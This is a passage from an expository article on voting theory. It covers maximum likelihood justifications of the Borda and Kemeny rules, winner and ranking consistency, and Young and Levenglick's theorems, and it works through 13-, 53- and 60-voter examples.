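- *b* is best: *q*⁹⁷ + *q*⁹⁵
- *a* is best: *q*⁸³ + *q*⁸¹

When *p* is close to 1, *q* is huge and the term *q*⁹⁹ outweighs all the others, so *c* is most likely to be best. When *p* is close to one half, *q* is barely above 1. If we write *q* as 1 + *e* for a tiny *e*, each power *q*ᵏ is approximately 1 + *ke*, so the sums are about 2 + 184*e* for *c*, 2 + 192*e* for *b* and 2 + 164*e* for *a*. Now *b* has the largest sum, because its two rankings are both fairly likely, while *c* has one very likely ranking and one unlikely one.

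When the probability that a vote on a pair is correct is close to one half, the candidate most likely to be best is always a Borda winner. Every ranking that puts a given candidate first includes that candidate's votes against every rival. Taken together, these rankings contain each of the remaining pairs equally often in both orders, so those pairs contribute the same amount whoever is first. The candidates therefore differ only in their total pairwise votes, which are their Borda scores (66 for *b*, 62 for *c* and 52 for *a*).

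The lead changes when *p* is about 0.556. If all six rankings were equally probable beforehand, each candidate has the following chance of being best.

| *p* | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 23% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.55 | 3% | 50% | 47% |
| 0.60 | under 1% | 39% | 61% |

Estimated from the votes, *p* is about 0.55, because the likeliest ranking agrees with 99 of the 180 pairwise votes. At that value *b* is slightly more likely than the Condorcet winner to be the best candidate, so the statistical argument does not clearly favour the Condorcet winner even in Condorcet's own example. In the 13-voter election, the likeliest ranking is always abc, but *b* is also the likeliest best candidate if *p* is below about 0.558. However, the Kemeny ranking in that election agrees with 64 per cent of the pairwise votes, which suggests a *p* high enough to favour *a*.

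The conflict shrinks as the electorate grows. With 600 voters divided in the same proportions as the 60, *b* is more likely to be best only if *p* is below about 0.506, which would make voters barely better than chance.

Elkind and Shah write in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* that Young's general analysis of the best candidate appears to be flawed. Young meant to assume a true ranking, but his calculation also allows the true comparisons among the remaining candidates to form a cycle. This does not affect the 60-voter result, because with three candidates only one pair remains once the best is fixed, and one pair cannot form a cycle.

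With more candidates, the error matters. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon, in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, report Young's conclusion that the maximin winner is most likely to be best when *p* is near 1. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, corrected the analysis and found that the candidate most likely to be best in that case is a Kemeny winner. They confirmed Young's result that a Borda winner is most likely to be best when *p* is near one half.

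Procaccia and colleagues also connected Borda's rule with Kemeny's. Suppose voters are very inaccurate and the task is to name the top *k* candidates in the correct order. The best method is Borda's rule when *k* = 1 and Kemeny's rule when *k* is the number of candidates. The values in between give a series of other rules. The best rule therefore depends on how much of the ranking one needs, even if everyone agrees about how voters make mistakes.

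### Ballots without cycles

Condorcet's independence assumption does not fit ranked ballots. Suppose the true ranking is abc and a voter judges each pair independently, with probability *p* of being correct. The voter will prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* with probability *p*²(1 − *p*), and will hold the reverse cycle with probability *p*(1 − *p*)². These add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so when *p* is 0.6 the model predicts that 24 per cent of voters hold cyclic opinions, which they cannot express on a ranked ballot.

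The usual fix is the Mallows model, which the statistician Colin Mallows introduced in 1957. It works as if each voter judged the pairs as before, but started again whenever the result contained a cycle. A ballot at Kendall tau distance *d* from the true ranking then has a probability proportional to 1/*q*ᵈ. With three candidates and *p* = 0.6, a voter casts the true ranking with probability 28 per cent, each ranking one swap away with 19 per cent, each ranking two swaps away with 13 per cent, and the reverse ranking with 8 per cent.

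The discarding multiplies every probability by the same constant, whatever the true ranking. The likelihood of a set of ballots is therefore still proportional to 1/*q* raised to the total distance, and the Kemeny ranking still maximises it. The calculations for the best candidate in the 60-voter example also still hold.

Elkind and Shah used this model to test how often the unknown *p* affects who wins. They simulated elections with five or seven voters and five or seven candidates, and listed every candidate who was most likely to be the best for at least one value of *p*. The list contained only one candidate more than 80 per cent of the time, so examples like Condorcet's are uncommon under these conditions.

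### Changing how voters make mistakes

The model still makes specific assumptions about how voters err. Voters probably find it easier to tell an excellent candidate from a terrible one than to separate two similar ones. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon returned to independent pairwise judgements and let *p* rise with the distance between two candidates in the true ranking. A majority then counts for more when the proposed ranking puts the two candidates far apart.

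The 60-voter example shows how sensitive the result is to the assumed errors. Suppose voters are right 60 per cent of the time about neighbours in the true ranking. If they are right more than about 63 per cent of the time about the top and bottom candidates, the most likely ranking changes from cba to bca, which puts *b* ahead of *c*, the Condorcet winner. The new ranking places *b* and *a*, the pair with the widest margin, at opposite ends, and this outweighs the narrow majority for *c* over *b*. In the Mallows model with *p* = 0.6, voters are also better at distant pairs, ordering the top and bottom candidates correctly 66 per cent of the time. Kemeny's rule still gives the most likely ranking there because the judgements are not independent.

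Voters may also differ in skill. If their accuracy is known, Young's version of the rule gives each voter a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is that voter's accuracy. A voter who is right 90 per cent of the time then counts about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60 per cent of the time. This makes sense for a panel of forecasters with track records, but it abandons anonymity, which few people would accept in a public election.

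Some ballots may not be honest judgements. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) warns that one outlying ballot can badly distort many maximum likelihood estimates, and that a few colluding voters could exploit this. A deeper objection is that there may be no true ranking to find. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that one exists potentially "fundamentally flawed" where people have legitimate differences of opinion. People have such differences in many elections for public office, where the case for Kemeny's rule has to rest on its other properties.

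### Other rules as best estimates

Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, first presented in 2005, started with familiar voting rules and asked of each whether some model of voters' errors makes it a maximum likelihood estimate. They required voters' errors to be independent and to follow the same probabilities for everyone. Without independence the question is trivial, because one can justify any rule by assuming that the sets of ballots on which it gives the wrong answer never occur.

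For every scoring rule, there is a model of voter error under which the rule's winner is the candidate most likely to be best. Suppose the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives the truly best candidate. The probability of all the ballots together is then proportional to 2 raised to that candidate's total score, so the candidate with the highest score is the most likely to be best. Under Borda's rule with three candidates, a voter puts the best candidate first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. In the 13-voter election, *b* has 16 points and *a* has 14, so under this model *b* is four times as likely as *a* to be best.

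For plurality, the same construction gives a voter probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of ranking the best candidate first, second and third. A voter who doesn't rank the best candidate first is as likely to rank it last as second, which is hard to believe of anyone who has thought about the whole ballot. Finding an error model for a rule therefore reveals an assumption that one can criticise.

One can also build such models from distances. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko show in *Distance Rationalization of Voting Rules* that Litvak's rule, which chooses the ranking with the smallest total footrule distance to the ballots, is also a maximum likelihood estimator.

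Conitzer and Sandholm prove that Copeland's rule, maximin and ranked pairs are not maximum likelihood rules if voters' errors are independent. Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest down, skipping any that would complete a cycle. The proof considers two groups of voters and then combines them. Because errors are independent, the likelihood of an outcome given all the ballots is the product of its likelihoods given each group's ballots. An outcome that maximises both likelihoods also maximises their product, so a maximum likelihood rule must keep any result on which the two groups agree. These three rules sometimes change it, whether the result is a winner or a ranking.

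This argument and Young and Levenglick's theorem that no Condorcet rule for choosing winners is consistent together imply that, with three or more candidates, no Condorcet rule can be the maximum likelihood estimate of the best candidate under any model with independent, identically distributed errors. Kemeny's rule is statistically justified only as a method of estimating the whole ranking.

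## Merging two electorates when one winner is chosen

If a candidate wins in the north of a city and also wins in the south, it seems obvious that the same candidate should win the city. Winner consistency, which many authors call reinforcement, turns this into an exact requirement. Write *f*(*P*) for the set of winners that a choice rule *f* selects from the ballots *P*, and *P* + *Q* for the ballots of two separate electorates counted together. The rule is winner-consistent if

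*f*(*P* + *Q*) = *f*(*P*) ∩ *f*(*Q*), whenever *f*(*P*) and *f*(*Q*) have at least one candidate in common.

If *a* and *b* tie in the north, and *b* and *c* tie in the south, the city must elect *b* alone. If the north elects *a* and the south elects *b*, the city may elect anyone.

The equation combines two conditions. Every candidate who wins in both districts must win the merged election, and no other candidate may win it. The second condition allows one district to break another's ties. If the north is undecided between *a* and *b* and the south elects only *a*, *b* cannot win the merged election. Brandt and colleagues show that each condition alone conflicts with Condorcet's principle.

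Under a rule without this property, the choice between one count and several could decide who takes office. A candidate who won every district but lost the election would have an obvious grievance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result the multiple districts paradox and relates it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

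Condorcet rules are not the only ones with this problem. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers those ballots to the next candidate on them. Suppose each of two districts has 13 voters:

- In the north, four voters put *a* first, six put *c* first, and three cast bac. The rule removes *b*, and *a* beats *c* by 7 to 6.
- In the south, four voters put *a* first, six put *b* first, and three cast cab. The rule removes *c*, and *a* beats *b* by 7 to 6.

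In the merged election, *a* has eight first places and *b* and *c* have nine each, so *a* is eliminated first despite winning both districts.

### Scoring rules, and only scoring rules

Scoring rules can never do this. If *x* has the highest total in both districts, it also has the highest combined total. A rival can match that combined total only by matching *x* in each district, which makes the rival a winner in both.

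The same reasoning covers a rule that breaks ties with a second set of points, such as plurality with ties broken by Borda scores. Young proved in 1975 that, if the supply of potential voters is unlimited, the anonymous, neutral and winner-consistent choice rules are exactly the scoring rules, including those that break ties by a second score, a third, and so on. "Scoring rule" has a wider meaning here than before, since any points are allowed, even more for second place than for first.

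The proof treats elections as points in space. Since the rule is anonymous, only the number of ballots of each kind matters, so an election with three candidates is a list of six numbers. Consistency implies that copying every ballot the same number of times doesn't change the winners, so the rule can be extended to fractional numbers of ballots. Anonymity and neutrality force a three-way tie when there is one ballot of each of the six kinds. By consistency, adding these six ballots to any election or removing them doesn't change the winners. The rule can therefore be extended to negative numbers of ballots, so that it gives a result for every list of six fractions.

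The region of this space in which *a* is among the winners is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. This is because if *a* wins at two points, then by consistency *a* also wins at their sum and at every point on the line between them. The regions for *b* and *c* are convex for the same reason. Unless the rule always declares everyone tied, two regions can overlap only along their edges, because adding a tiny fraction of an election that *a* wins and *b* loses would break a tie between *a* and *b*. A flat boundary, or hyperplane, can then separate *a*'s region from *b*'s.

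Such a boundary amounts to a weight for each kind of ballot, with *a* ahead of *b* when the weights add up to more than zero. By neutrality, the weight of a ballot depends only on the places it gives *a* and *b*, and it changes sign if they trade places. Let *w*(1,2) be the weight of a ballot with *a* first and *b* second, and so on. The three ballots abc, bca and cab produce a tie, so they lie on the boundary, which gives

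*w*(1,2) + *w*(3,1) + *w*(2,3) = 0

Since *w*(3,1) = −*w*(1,3), we have *w*(1,2) = *w*(1,3) − *w*(2,3). If first place earns *w*(1,3) points, second place *w*(2,3) and last place none, then every weight is the points for *a*'s place minus the points for *b*'s, so *a* is ahead of *b* exactly when *a* has more points. On the boundary, where the points are equal, repeating the argument in one dimension fewer yields the second set of points.

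A further condition, continuity, rules out these extra tie-breaking scores. It requires that enough copies of one election outweigh any fixed group of additional voters. Plurality with Borda as the tie-breaker fails this condition. If equal numbers of voters cast abc and bca, then *a* and *b* tie on first places, and *b* wins on Borda score. One more abc ballot makes *a* the plurality winner, however many voters there were before.

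John Smith published a parallel result two years before Young, in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (*Econometrica*, Volume 41, Issue 6, 1973). He studied procedures that return a collective ranking in which candidates may tie. His condition, separability, applies to each pair of candidates: if a procedure ranks *a* above *b* for each of two groups of voters, it must also do so for the combined group. He proved that the neutral and separable procedures are the "generalized" point systems, in which some points may be infinitely smaller than others. This has the same effect as breaking ties by further scores. Kemeny's rule is not a point system, so it fails Smith's condition, although it is consistent when the two electorates agree on a whole ranking.

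### Why no Condorcet rule is consistent

Young's theorem already implies that no anonymous and neutral Condorcet rule is consistent, because Condorcet's 81-voter example shows that scoring rules can fail to elect the Condorcet winner. Young and Levenglick give a direct proof, a few lines long, that assumes neither anonymity nor neutrality. They credit the idea to Bengt Hansson.

District one is the 13-voter election with every ballot doubled, so twelve voters cast abc, ten cast bca and four cast cab. The majorities still form a cycle, and Kemeny's rule elects *a*. In district two, 14 voters cast acb and 13 cast cab, so *a* is the Condorcet winner. Any Condorcet rule that elects *a* in district one therefore elects *a* in both districts.

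| Comparison | District one | District two | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *b* | 16–10 | 27–0 | 43–10 |
| *a* against *c* | 12–14 | 14–13 | 26–27 |
| *c* against *b* | 4–22 | 27–0 | 31–22 |

Among all 53 voters, *c* beats both rivals. Every Condorcet rule must therefore elect *c*, while winner consistency requires *a*.

A rule that does not elect *a* in district one must elect another candidate, and each of those choices leads to a similar contradiction when district one is merged with a different second district.

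| Winner in district one | Ballots in district two | Result in district two | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | 16 bac, 13 abc | *b* beats *a* 16–13 and *c* 29–0 | *a* beats *b* 29–26 and *c* 41–14 |
| *c* | 22 cba, 13 bca | *c* beats *b* 22–13 and *a* 35–0 | *b* beats *c* 35–26 and *a* 45–16 |

Declaring a tie in district one doesn't help either, because one of the tied candidates would then be the only common winner of the two districts and would still lose the merged election.

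The construction works for any number of candidates and for any election without a weak Condorcet winner. Suppose such an election has *n* voters and the rule elects *x* when every ballot is doubled. Some candidate *y* beats *x* by *k* votes in the original election, and therefore by 2*k* in the doubled election, which serves as the first district. In the second district, *n* + *k* voters rank *x* first and *y* second, *n* voters rank *y* first and *x* second, and all of them rank the remaining candidates lower. *x* wins the second district by *k* votes, so *y* leads *x* by *k* overall. *y* also beats every other candidate overall, because the second district has more voters than the first and they all rank *y* above everyone except *x*.

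Young and Levenglick's version usually needs no doubling, because they define a Condorcet rule more strictly, as one that elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners whenever there are any. Merging the original 13 ballots with the same 27 gives a 20 to 20 tie between *a* and *c*, who both beat *b*. Their definition requires both to win, but consistency allows only *a*. They prove that no such rule can be consistent on any collection of elections that includes every election with a weak Condorcet winner and at least one without.

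All Condorcet rules are consistent as long as each district has a Condorcet winner, because if *x* beats every rival in both districts, the margins add up and *x* beats every rival in the merged election. Under Young and Levenglick's stricter definition, weak Condorcet winners common to both districts also win the merged election, but other candidates can win with them. Young and Levenglick are therefore only half right when they say that consistency is easy to see in this case too. Suppose one district has the ballots acb and cba, and the other has abc and bca. The weak Condorcet winners are *a* and *c* in the first and *a* and *b* in the second, so consistency requires that only *a* win the merged election. But there every pair splits two to two, so all three candidates are weak Condorcet winners and all three win. The 53-voter example violates even the weaker requirement that common winners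 keep winning.

### How few voters are enough

Brandt and colleagues present a proof that needs only nine voters instead of 53, which they attribute to Keyvan Kardel. Six voters form a balanced cycle, with two ballots each of abc, bca and cab. The three candidates are in the same position, so one can assume that *a* is among the winners, renaming the candidates if necessary. Three more voters cast acb, acb and cab, which makes *a* their Condorcet winner. With all nine ballots, however, *c* beats both *a* and *b* by 5 to 4.

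If the rule has to be anonymous and neutral, five voters are enough:

1. A single voter with the ballot cab must elect *c*.
2. Two voters with the ballots abc and bac cannot have *c* among their winners. If they did, adding the cab voter would have to leave *c* winning, but *a* is the Condorcet winner of those three ballots. By symmetry, the two voters elect both *a* and *b*.
3. Three voters with the ballots abc, bca and cab must produce a three-way tie.
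4. Merging the two voters with the three must therefore elect both *a* and *b*. But *a* beats *b* and *c* by 3 to 2, so a Condorcet rule has to elect *a* alone.

The merged five-voter election also shows directly why scoring rules cannot satisfy Condorcet's principle. Both *a* and *b* have two first places, two second places and one last place. A scoring rule therefore gives them equal totals, whatever points it awards for each position, and using further scores cannot break the tie. An observation by Florian Grundbacher, which Brandt and colleagues report, led to this example.

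Eight is the smallest number of voters at which no Condorcet rule can be consistent, if rules may treat voters or candidates unequally. Hervé Moulin asked for this number in a 2022 lecture in Paris, and Brandt and colleagues found it with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. They could write out a proof by hand for anonymous rules, which treat all voters equally, but the shortest proofs they could extract without anonymity involve hundreds or thousands of different elections. They also constructed a Condorcet rule that is consistent for up to seven voters. It chooses among the maximin winners by an intricate table of points that favours some candidates over others, which makes it unsuitable for real use.

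Kemeny's rule violates consistency when it is used only to choose winners. One voter with the ballot acb elects *a*, and three voters with the ballots abc, bca and cab elect all three candidates. Winner consistency then requires the four voters together to elect *a* alone. But *c* ties with both *a* and *b* in the combined election. The rankings abc, acb and cab are equally close to the ballots, and no ranking is closer, so both *a* and *c* are Kemeny winners.

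### Do balanced cycles cancel out?

One can respond to the theorem by giving up Condorcet's principle or by giving up winner consistency. Saari (1999), a mathematician and the best-known modern defender of Borda's rule, calls the Condorcet winner a "seriously flawed" standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates his argument with Condorcet's 81 voters, for whom *a* is the Condorcet winner and *b* the Borda winner. It divides them into three groups:

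- 30 voters, ten each for abc, bca and cab,
- three voters, one each for acb, cba and bac,
- 48 voters, of whom 20 cast abc and 28 cast bac.

The first two groups are balanced cycles. Each puts every candidate first, second and last equally often, so the opinions within each group seem to cancel out. The other 48 voters prefer *b* to *a* by 28 to 20 and unanimously put *c* last. Borda's rule, plurality and every Condorcet rule elect *b* from these 48 ballots. On this view, *a* becomes the Condorcet winner only because pairwise majorities are affected by voters who collectively expressed no preference.

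Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki made cancellation a separate requirement, that adding a balanced cycle to an election should never stop a winner from winning. They proved that no Condorcet rule satisfies it. Every winner-consistent rule that meets the two fairness conditions, anonymity and neutrality, does satisfy it, because all three candidates tie in the balanced cycle, so the candidates who win in both groups are exactly the original winners. The key equation in the sketch of Young's proof came from the same fact about cycles.

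But these 30 voters are balanced only when all three candidates are considered together. Between *a* and *b*, they prefer *a* by 20 to 10, and if *c* had never stood, nobody would say they had no collective preference. Borda and Condorcet disagreed over much the same question of whether that majority for *a* should still count when *c* is present. Risse, in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, defends the pairwise approach against Saari, arguing that Saari's case for Borda gives supporters of pairwise comparison no reason to change their minds.

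In *Split Cycle*, which proposes a new Condorcet rule, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) reject winner consistency as a general requirement. They ask why a rule that has all the ballots should be bound by what it would have chosen from only some of them. Their example has the same structure as the nine-voter election. Among the six voters in the balanced cycle, *c* beats *a* by 4 to 2, but fairness requires a three-way tie, so that lead has no effect on the result. The other three voters all put *b* last and prefer *a* to *c* by 2 to 1. Once they join, *b* no longer beats *c*, which breaks the cycle, and *c*'s two-vote lead over *a* among the first six outweighs *a*'s one-vote lead among the other three.

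The 53-voter example fits this diagnosis well. In district one, a majority prefers *c* to *a*, and Kemeny's rule elects *a* only because *c* loses so heavily to *b*. In district two, *b* has no support, and *a* wins by narrowly beating *c*. Both districts elect *a*, but for conflicting reasons, and when their ballots are combined, the reason *a* won in district one no longer applies.

Brandt and colleagues point out that the nine-voter proof needs winner consistency only when one of the districts has a Condorcet winner, and they find the requirement particularly compelling in such cases. The 53-voter example is one of them. Candidate *a* is winning until 27 new voters arrive, and *a* then loses even though *a* is also the strongest candidate among the new voters. This comes close to violating participation, the principle that voters should not get a worse result by voting. It is not quite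 the same, because 13 of the 27 new voters prefer *c* to *a* and so welcome the change.

Maximum likelihood rules with independent, identically distributed votes are consistent, as Holliday and Pacuit acknowledge. This supports the axiom for choosing a single winner only if the probability of a ballot depends solely on who the best candidate is. In Condorcet's own model, that probability depends on the whole true ranking, and the best estimate of the winner can violate winner consistency.

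The 53-voter election shows this too. Suppose voters judge each pair correctly 60 per cent of the time and all six rankings were equally likely beforehand. Candidate *a* has a 78 per cent chance of being the best candidate given district one's ballots, and a 60 per cent chance given district two's. Given all 53 ballots, however, *c* has a 59 per cent chance and *a* only 41 per cent. Someone who knew only that both districts favoured *a* would mistakenly become more confident in *a*. The most likely ranking is abc in district one and acb in district two, so the districts agree on the winner but not on the order of the other two candidates.

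## Merging two electorates when a full ranking is chosen

In the 53-voter election, Kemeny's rule elects *a* in both districts but *c* in the merged electorate. The rule ranks the candidates abc in district one, acb in district two and cab in the merged electorate. When the output is a full ranking, this does not violate consistency, because the two districts' rankings differ and consistency only requires the merged electorate to keep a ranking they share.

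Ranking consistency applies the earlier requirement to whole rankings. If *f*(*P*) now stands for the set of rankings that a ranking rule returns for the ballots *P*, the rule is ranking-consistent when

*f*(*P* + *Q*) = *f*(*P*) ∩ *f*(*Q*), whenever *f*(*P*) and *f*(*Q*) have at least one ranking in common.

If the north returns only abc, and the south returns abc and bac as a tie, the city must return abc alone.

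This requirement applies less often than winner consistency, but it is not strictly weaker. Young and Levenglick point out that a rule can choose winners consistently while its rankings are inconsistent, for example, by putting the Borda winner first and ordering the other candidates by an erratic method.

Under ranking consistency, a candidate can still win every district and lose the election, because the condition applies only when the districts choose the same ranking. With ten candidates, two real electorates would rarely do so. The condition is much more powerful as an axiom, because it also covers small, contrived electorates with many tied rankings, and their results determine what the rule must do elsewhere.

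### Why Kemeny's rule is consistent

Kemeny's rule picks the rankings that agree with the most pairwise votes. When two districts merge, a ranking's total agreements are the sum of its agreements in each district. If a ranking *r* has the most agreements in both districts, no other ranking can have a higher sum. Another ranking can equal that sum only by matching *r* in each district, since it cannot exceed *r* in either. In that case, the best rankings for the merged electorate are exactly those that are best in both districts.

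The argument breaks down for winners because a candidate can come first in several rankings. These are the agreements in the 53-voter election for the three rankings that matter:

| Ranking | District one | District two | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 50 | 41 | 91 |
| acb | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| cab | 34 | 67 | 101 |

Candidate *a* wins district one because the ranking abc has the most agreements there (50), and wins district two because acb has the most there (68). No single ranking reaches both totals. The ranking cab is best in neither district but has the highest sum across the two.

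Zwicker gives a geometric version of the proof, in which each ranking is a corner of a cube. The average ballot of a merged electorate lies on the straight line between the average ballots of its two districts. The points at least as close to one ranking's corner as to any other's form a convex region. If both districts' averages lie in that region, so does the merged average.

### The Condorcet condition for neighbours

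Young and Levenglick's main theorem says that Kemeny's rule is the only ranking rule that is neutral, ranking-consistent and Condorcet. "Condorcet" has a special meaning here, with two clauses:

- If *x* beats *y* head to head, no ranking that the rule returns has *y* directly above *x*.
- If *x* and *y* tie head to head and are neighbours in a ranking that the rule returns, the rule also returns the ranking with the two exchanged.

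Kemeny's rule satisfies both clauses, by the earlier argument about swapping neighbouring candidates. The first clause is enough to put a Condorcet winner first and a Condorcet loser last.

Many authors state the theorem with only the requirement that a Condorcet winner come first. Lederer (2024), in *Bivariate Scoring Rules*, calls this a frequent error and gives a 2016 chapter by Zwicker as a prominent case. Zwicker had stated both clauses in 2004, conceding that they "may sound a bit peculiar at first". *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) refers loosely to the unique "Condorcet extension", a term that usually means a rule that elects the Condorcet winner.

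With the weaker wording, the theorem is false for three or more candidates. One counterexample is the rule that finds the Kemeny rankings and then swaps the last two places in each. This rule is neutral and puts a Condorcet winner first. It is also ranking-consistent, because the swap turns different rankings into different rankings, so two electorates share a result after the swap exactly when they shared one before. But it is not Kemeny's rule, since it gives a single voter with the ballot abc the ranking acb.

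Requiring faithfulness, which means that an electorate of one voter gets that voter's ballot, would exclude that rule but not a rule that breaks ties among Kemeny rankings in favour of the smallest sum of squared distances. For two voters with the ballots abc and bca, the Kemeny rankings are abc, bac and bca. Their sums of squares are 4, 2 and 4, so the rule returns only bac. This rule is neutral, ranking-consistent and faithful, and it satisfies the first clause. It violates the second clause, which requires it to return abc as well as bac because *a* and *b* tie.

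The first clause extends the majority principle from the top place to every pair of neighbours in the ranking. The second rules out extra tie-breakers. It also shows that only the margins matter, which makes the uniqueness proof much easier.

### Only the margins matter

Suppose the electorates *P* and *P*′ have no voters in common but have the same margins. Let *Q* be a third electorate with the opposite margins, obtained, for example, by reversing every ballot in *P*. In *P* + *Q*, every pair of candidates ties. The rule must return at least one ranking, and by the second clause, swapping any two neighbours in that ranking gives another ranking the rule returns. Repeated swaps produce every other ranking, so the rule returns them all. The same holds for *P*′ + *Q*.

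An electorate that returns every ranking has no effect when it joins another. Consistency therefore gives

*f*(*P*) = *f*(*P* + *P*′ + *Q*) = *f*(*P*′)

In the first equation, the electorate without effect is *P*′ + *Q*, and in the second it is *P* + *Q*. If the original electorates have voters in common, one can compare each with a third electorate that has the same margins and shares no voters with either.

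The theorem does not need to assume anonymity because the result depends only on the margins, which stay the same when voters exchange ballots. Working with margins also makes the problem much smaller, since an election with five candidates has 120 possible ballots but only ten margins.

### How the axioms settle the 13-voter election

The axioms determine the result of the 13-voter election without any reference to distances or agreements. Its voters divide into three groups:

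| Group | Ballots | Majorities | Rankings the rule must return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | abc, bca, cab | *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *a*, all by 1 | abc, bca, cab |
| Two | abc, cab | *a* beats *b* by 2, other pairs tie | abc, acb, cab |
| Three | four abc, four bca | *b* beats *c* by 8, other pairs tie | abc, bac, bca |

In group one, the first clause rules out any ranking with *b* directly above *a*, *c* directly above *b*, or *a* directly above *c*. This leaves only abc, bca and cab. Renaming *a* as *b*, *b* as *c* and *c* as *a* leaves the margins unchanged, so by neutrality the rule must return all three rankings if it returns any of them.

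In group two, *c* ties with both rivals, so it can move to any position in a ranking the rule returns. The rule cannot return a ranking with *b* above *a*, because moving *c* to either end would leave *b* directly above *a*, although *a* beats *b*. The rule therefore returns *a* above *b*, with *c* in any of the three positions. Group three works in the same way, with *a* as the candidate that can move.

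The only ranking in all three lists is abc. By consistency, the rule must return abc and nothing else for the 13 voters together.

The same method works for every election with three candidates. Suppose abc is a Kemeny ranking. If *c* beats *a* by *t* votes, then *a* must beat *b*, and *b* must beat *c*, by at least *t* votes, because Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest majority in a cycle. The election then has the same margins as *t* copies of the balanced cycle plus any extra votes for *a* over *b* and for *b* over *c*. If *c* does not beat *a*, the election has the same margins as a combination of electorates that each have one majority, for *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* or *a* over *c*, and ties between the other two pairs.

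The axioms determine the result in each component, so any rule that satisfies them gives the same result there as Kemeny's rule, which also satisfies them. Since abc is in every component's result, consistency implies that the full result under both rules is the intersection of the component results. The two rules therefore agree whenever abc is a Kemeny ranking, and by neutrality the same holds for the other five rankings.

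An odd number of voters cannot produce a tie, so no electorate can have a margin of 1 for one pair and ties for all the others. Young and Levenglick solve this technical problem by allowing fractions of voters, as Young did in his proof for scoring rules. This extends the rule to every table of fractional margins.

### Four or more candidates

With more candidates, listing the building blocks becomes impractical, so Young and Levenglick treat a table of margins as a point in space, with one coordinate for each pair of candidates. As in Young's proof for scoring rules, the points at which the rule returns a particular ranking form a convex region, and a flat boundary separates the regions for any two rankings *r* and *s*.

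The boundary between the rankings *r* and *s* assigns a weight to each pair of candidates. Under Kemeny's rule, it gives the same weight to every pair that *r* and *s* order differently, and no weight to the other pairs. The proof has to show that every rule satisfying the axioms has these same boundaries.

Take the rankings abcd and bcda, which disagree about *a* and *b*, *a* and *c*, and *a* and *d*.

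1. Both rankings put *b* above *c*. If *b* beats *c* and all other pairs tie, every ranking with *b* above *c* is a result, including these two. That electorate lies on the boundary between them, so the pair *b*, *c* has weight zero. The same argument covers every pair on which they agree.
2. Now let *a*, *b* and *c* form a balanced cycle while *d* ties with everyone. The three-candidate case shows that the results order these three candidates as abc, bca or cab, with *d* anywhere. Both abcd and bcda are among them, so this electorate also lies on the boundary. The weights must therefore cancel around the cycle. Since *b*, *c* has no weight, *a*, *b* and *a*, *c* must have equal weights.
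3. A cycle of *a*, *b* and *d* shows in the same way that *a*, *b* and *a*, *d* have equal weights.

The boundary between these two rankings is therefore the same as under Kemeny's rule. Step 2 depends on a chain of links between disputed pairs. Each link connects two disputed pairs that share a candidate, provided the two rankings agree about the remaining pair among those three candidates. Some pairs of rankings have no such chain. For example, abcd and badc disagree only about *a*, *b* and about *c*, *d*, which have no candidate in common.

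The proof doesn't need to compare those rankings directly. In Zwicker's geometry, each ranking is a corner of the cube. Young and Levenglick call the solid with exactly these corners the permutation polytope. A theorem of Alan Hoffman's shows that an edge joins two rankings exactly when the links connect all their disputed pairs. For example, an edge joins abcd and bcda, but not abcd and badc.

A Kemeny ranking is a corner that lies farthest in the direction given by the margins. If a corner is not the farthest, one of the corners joined to it by an edge is farther. For example, if badc has more agreements than abcd, then bacd or abdc must also have more, since swapping a and b, or swapping c and d, must be an improvement. A ranking is therefore a Kemeny ranking if it has at least as many agreements as each of its neighbours on the solid, and every ranking that the unknown rule returns meets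 this condition.

It remains to show that the rule returns all tied Kemeny rankings. Suppose it returned only one of two tied rankings that are neighbours on the solid. Another boundary would then have to separate the two among the elections in which they tie, but the same calculation of weights shows that every weight in this boundary would be zero. A path of edges through other tied rankings connects any two Kemeny rankings, so the rule must return all of them.

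Levenglick had earlier used six properties to characterise Kemeny's rule for two and three candidates. Young and Levenglick's theorem covers any number of candidates and needs only three properties. They observe in their conclusion that Kemeny found axioms for a distance between rankings, but that the important properties are those of the rule that uses the distance. Their theorem does not depend on the Kendall tau distance seeming natural.

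### A weaker axiom leaves three rules

Young and Levenglick prove a stronger result using a weaker axiom, which is only a small part of the Condorcet condition. The axiom applies to a neutralised candidate, meaning one that ties head to head with every rival. If such a candidate swaps places with a neighbour in a returned ranking, the rule must also return the new ranking. The axiom places no requirement on a candidate that beats another.

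Borda's rule fails even this test. With the two ballots abc and bca, *a* ties with both *b* and *c*, so abc, bac and bca should all be acceptable or all unacceptable. Borda's rule gives *a* 2 points, *b* 3 and *c* 1, so it returns only bac.

With neutrality and ranking consistency, the weaker axiom leaves exactly three rules:

- Kemeny's rule,
- its reverse, which turns every Kemeny ranking upside down,
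- the trivial rule, which always declares all rankings tied.

The proof starts with two candidates and neutralises all the others. A neutral and consistent rule can put the majority's choice first, put it last, or always declare a tie, and this determines its results for larger sets of candidates. If the majority's choice wins, an electorate that unanimously ranks the candidates abc must get abc, because its margins are the sum of three simpler tables, with one majority each for *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *a* over *c*, and only abc respects all three. If the minority's choice wins, the same reasoning gives the reverse ranking. If two candidates always tie, larger sets always tie too.

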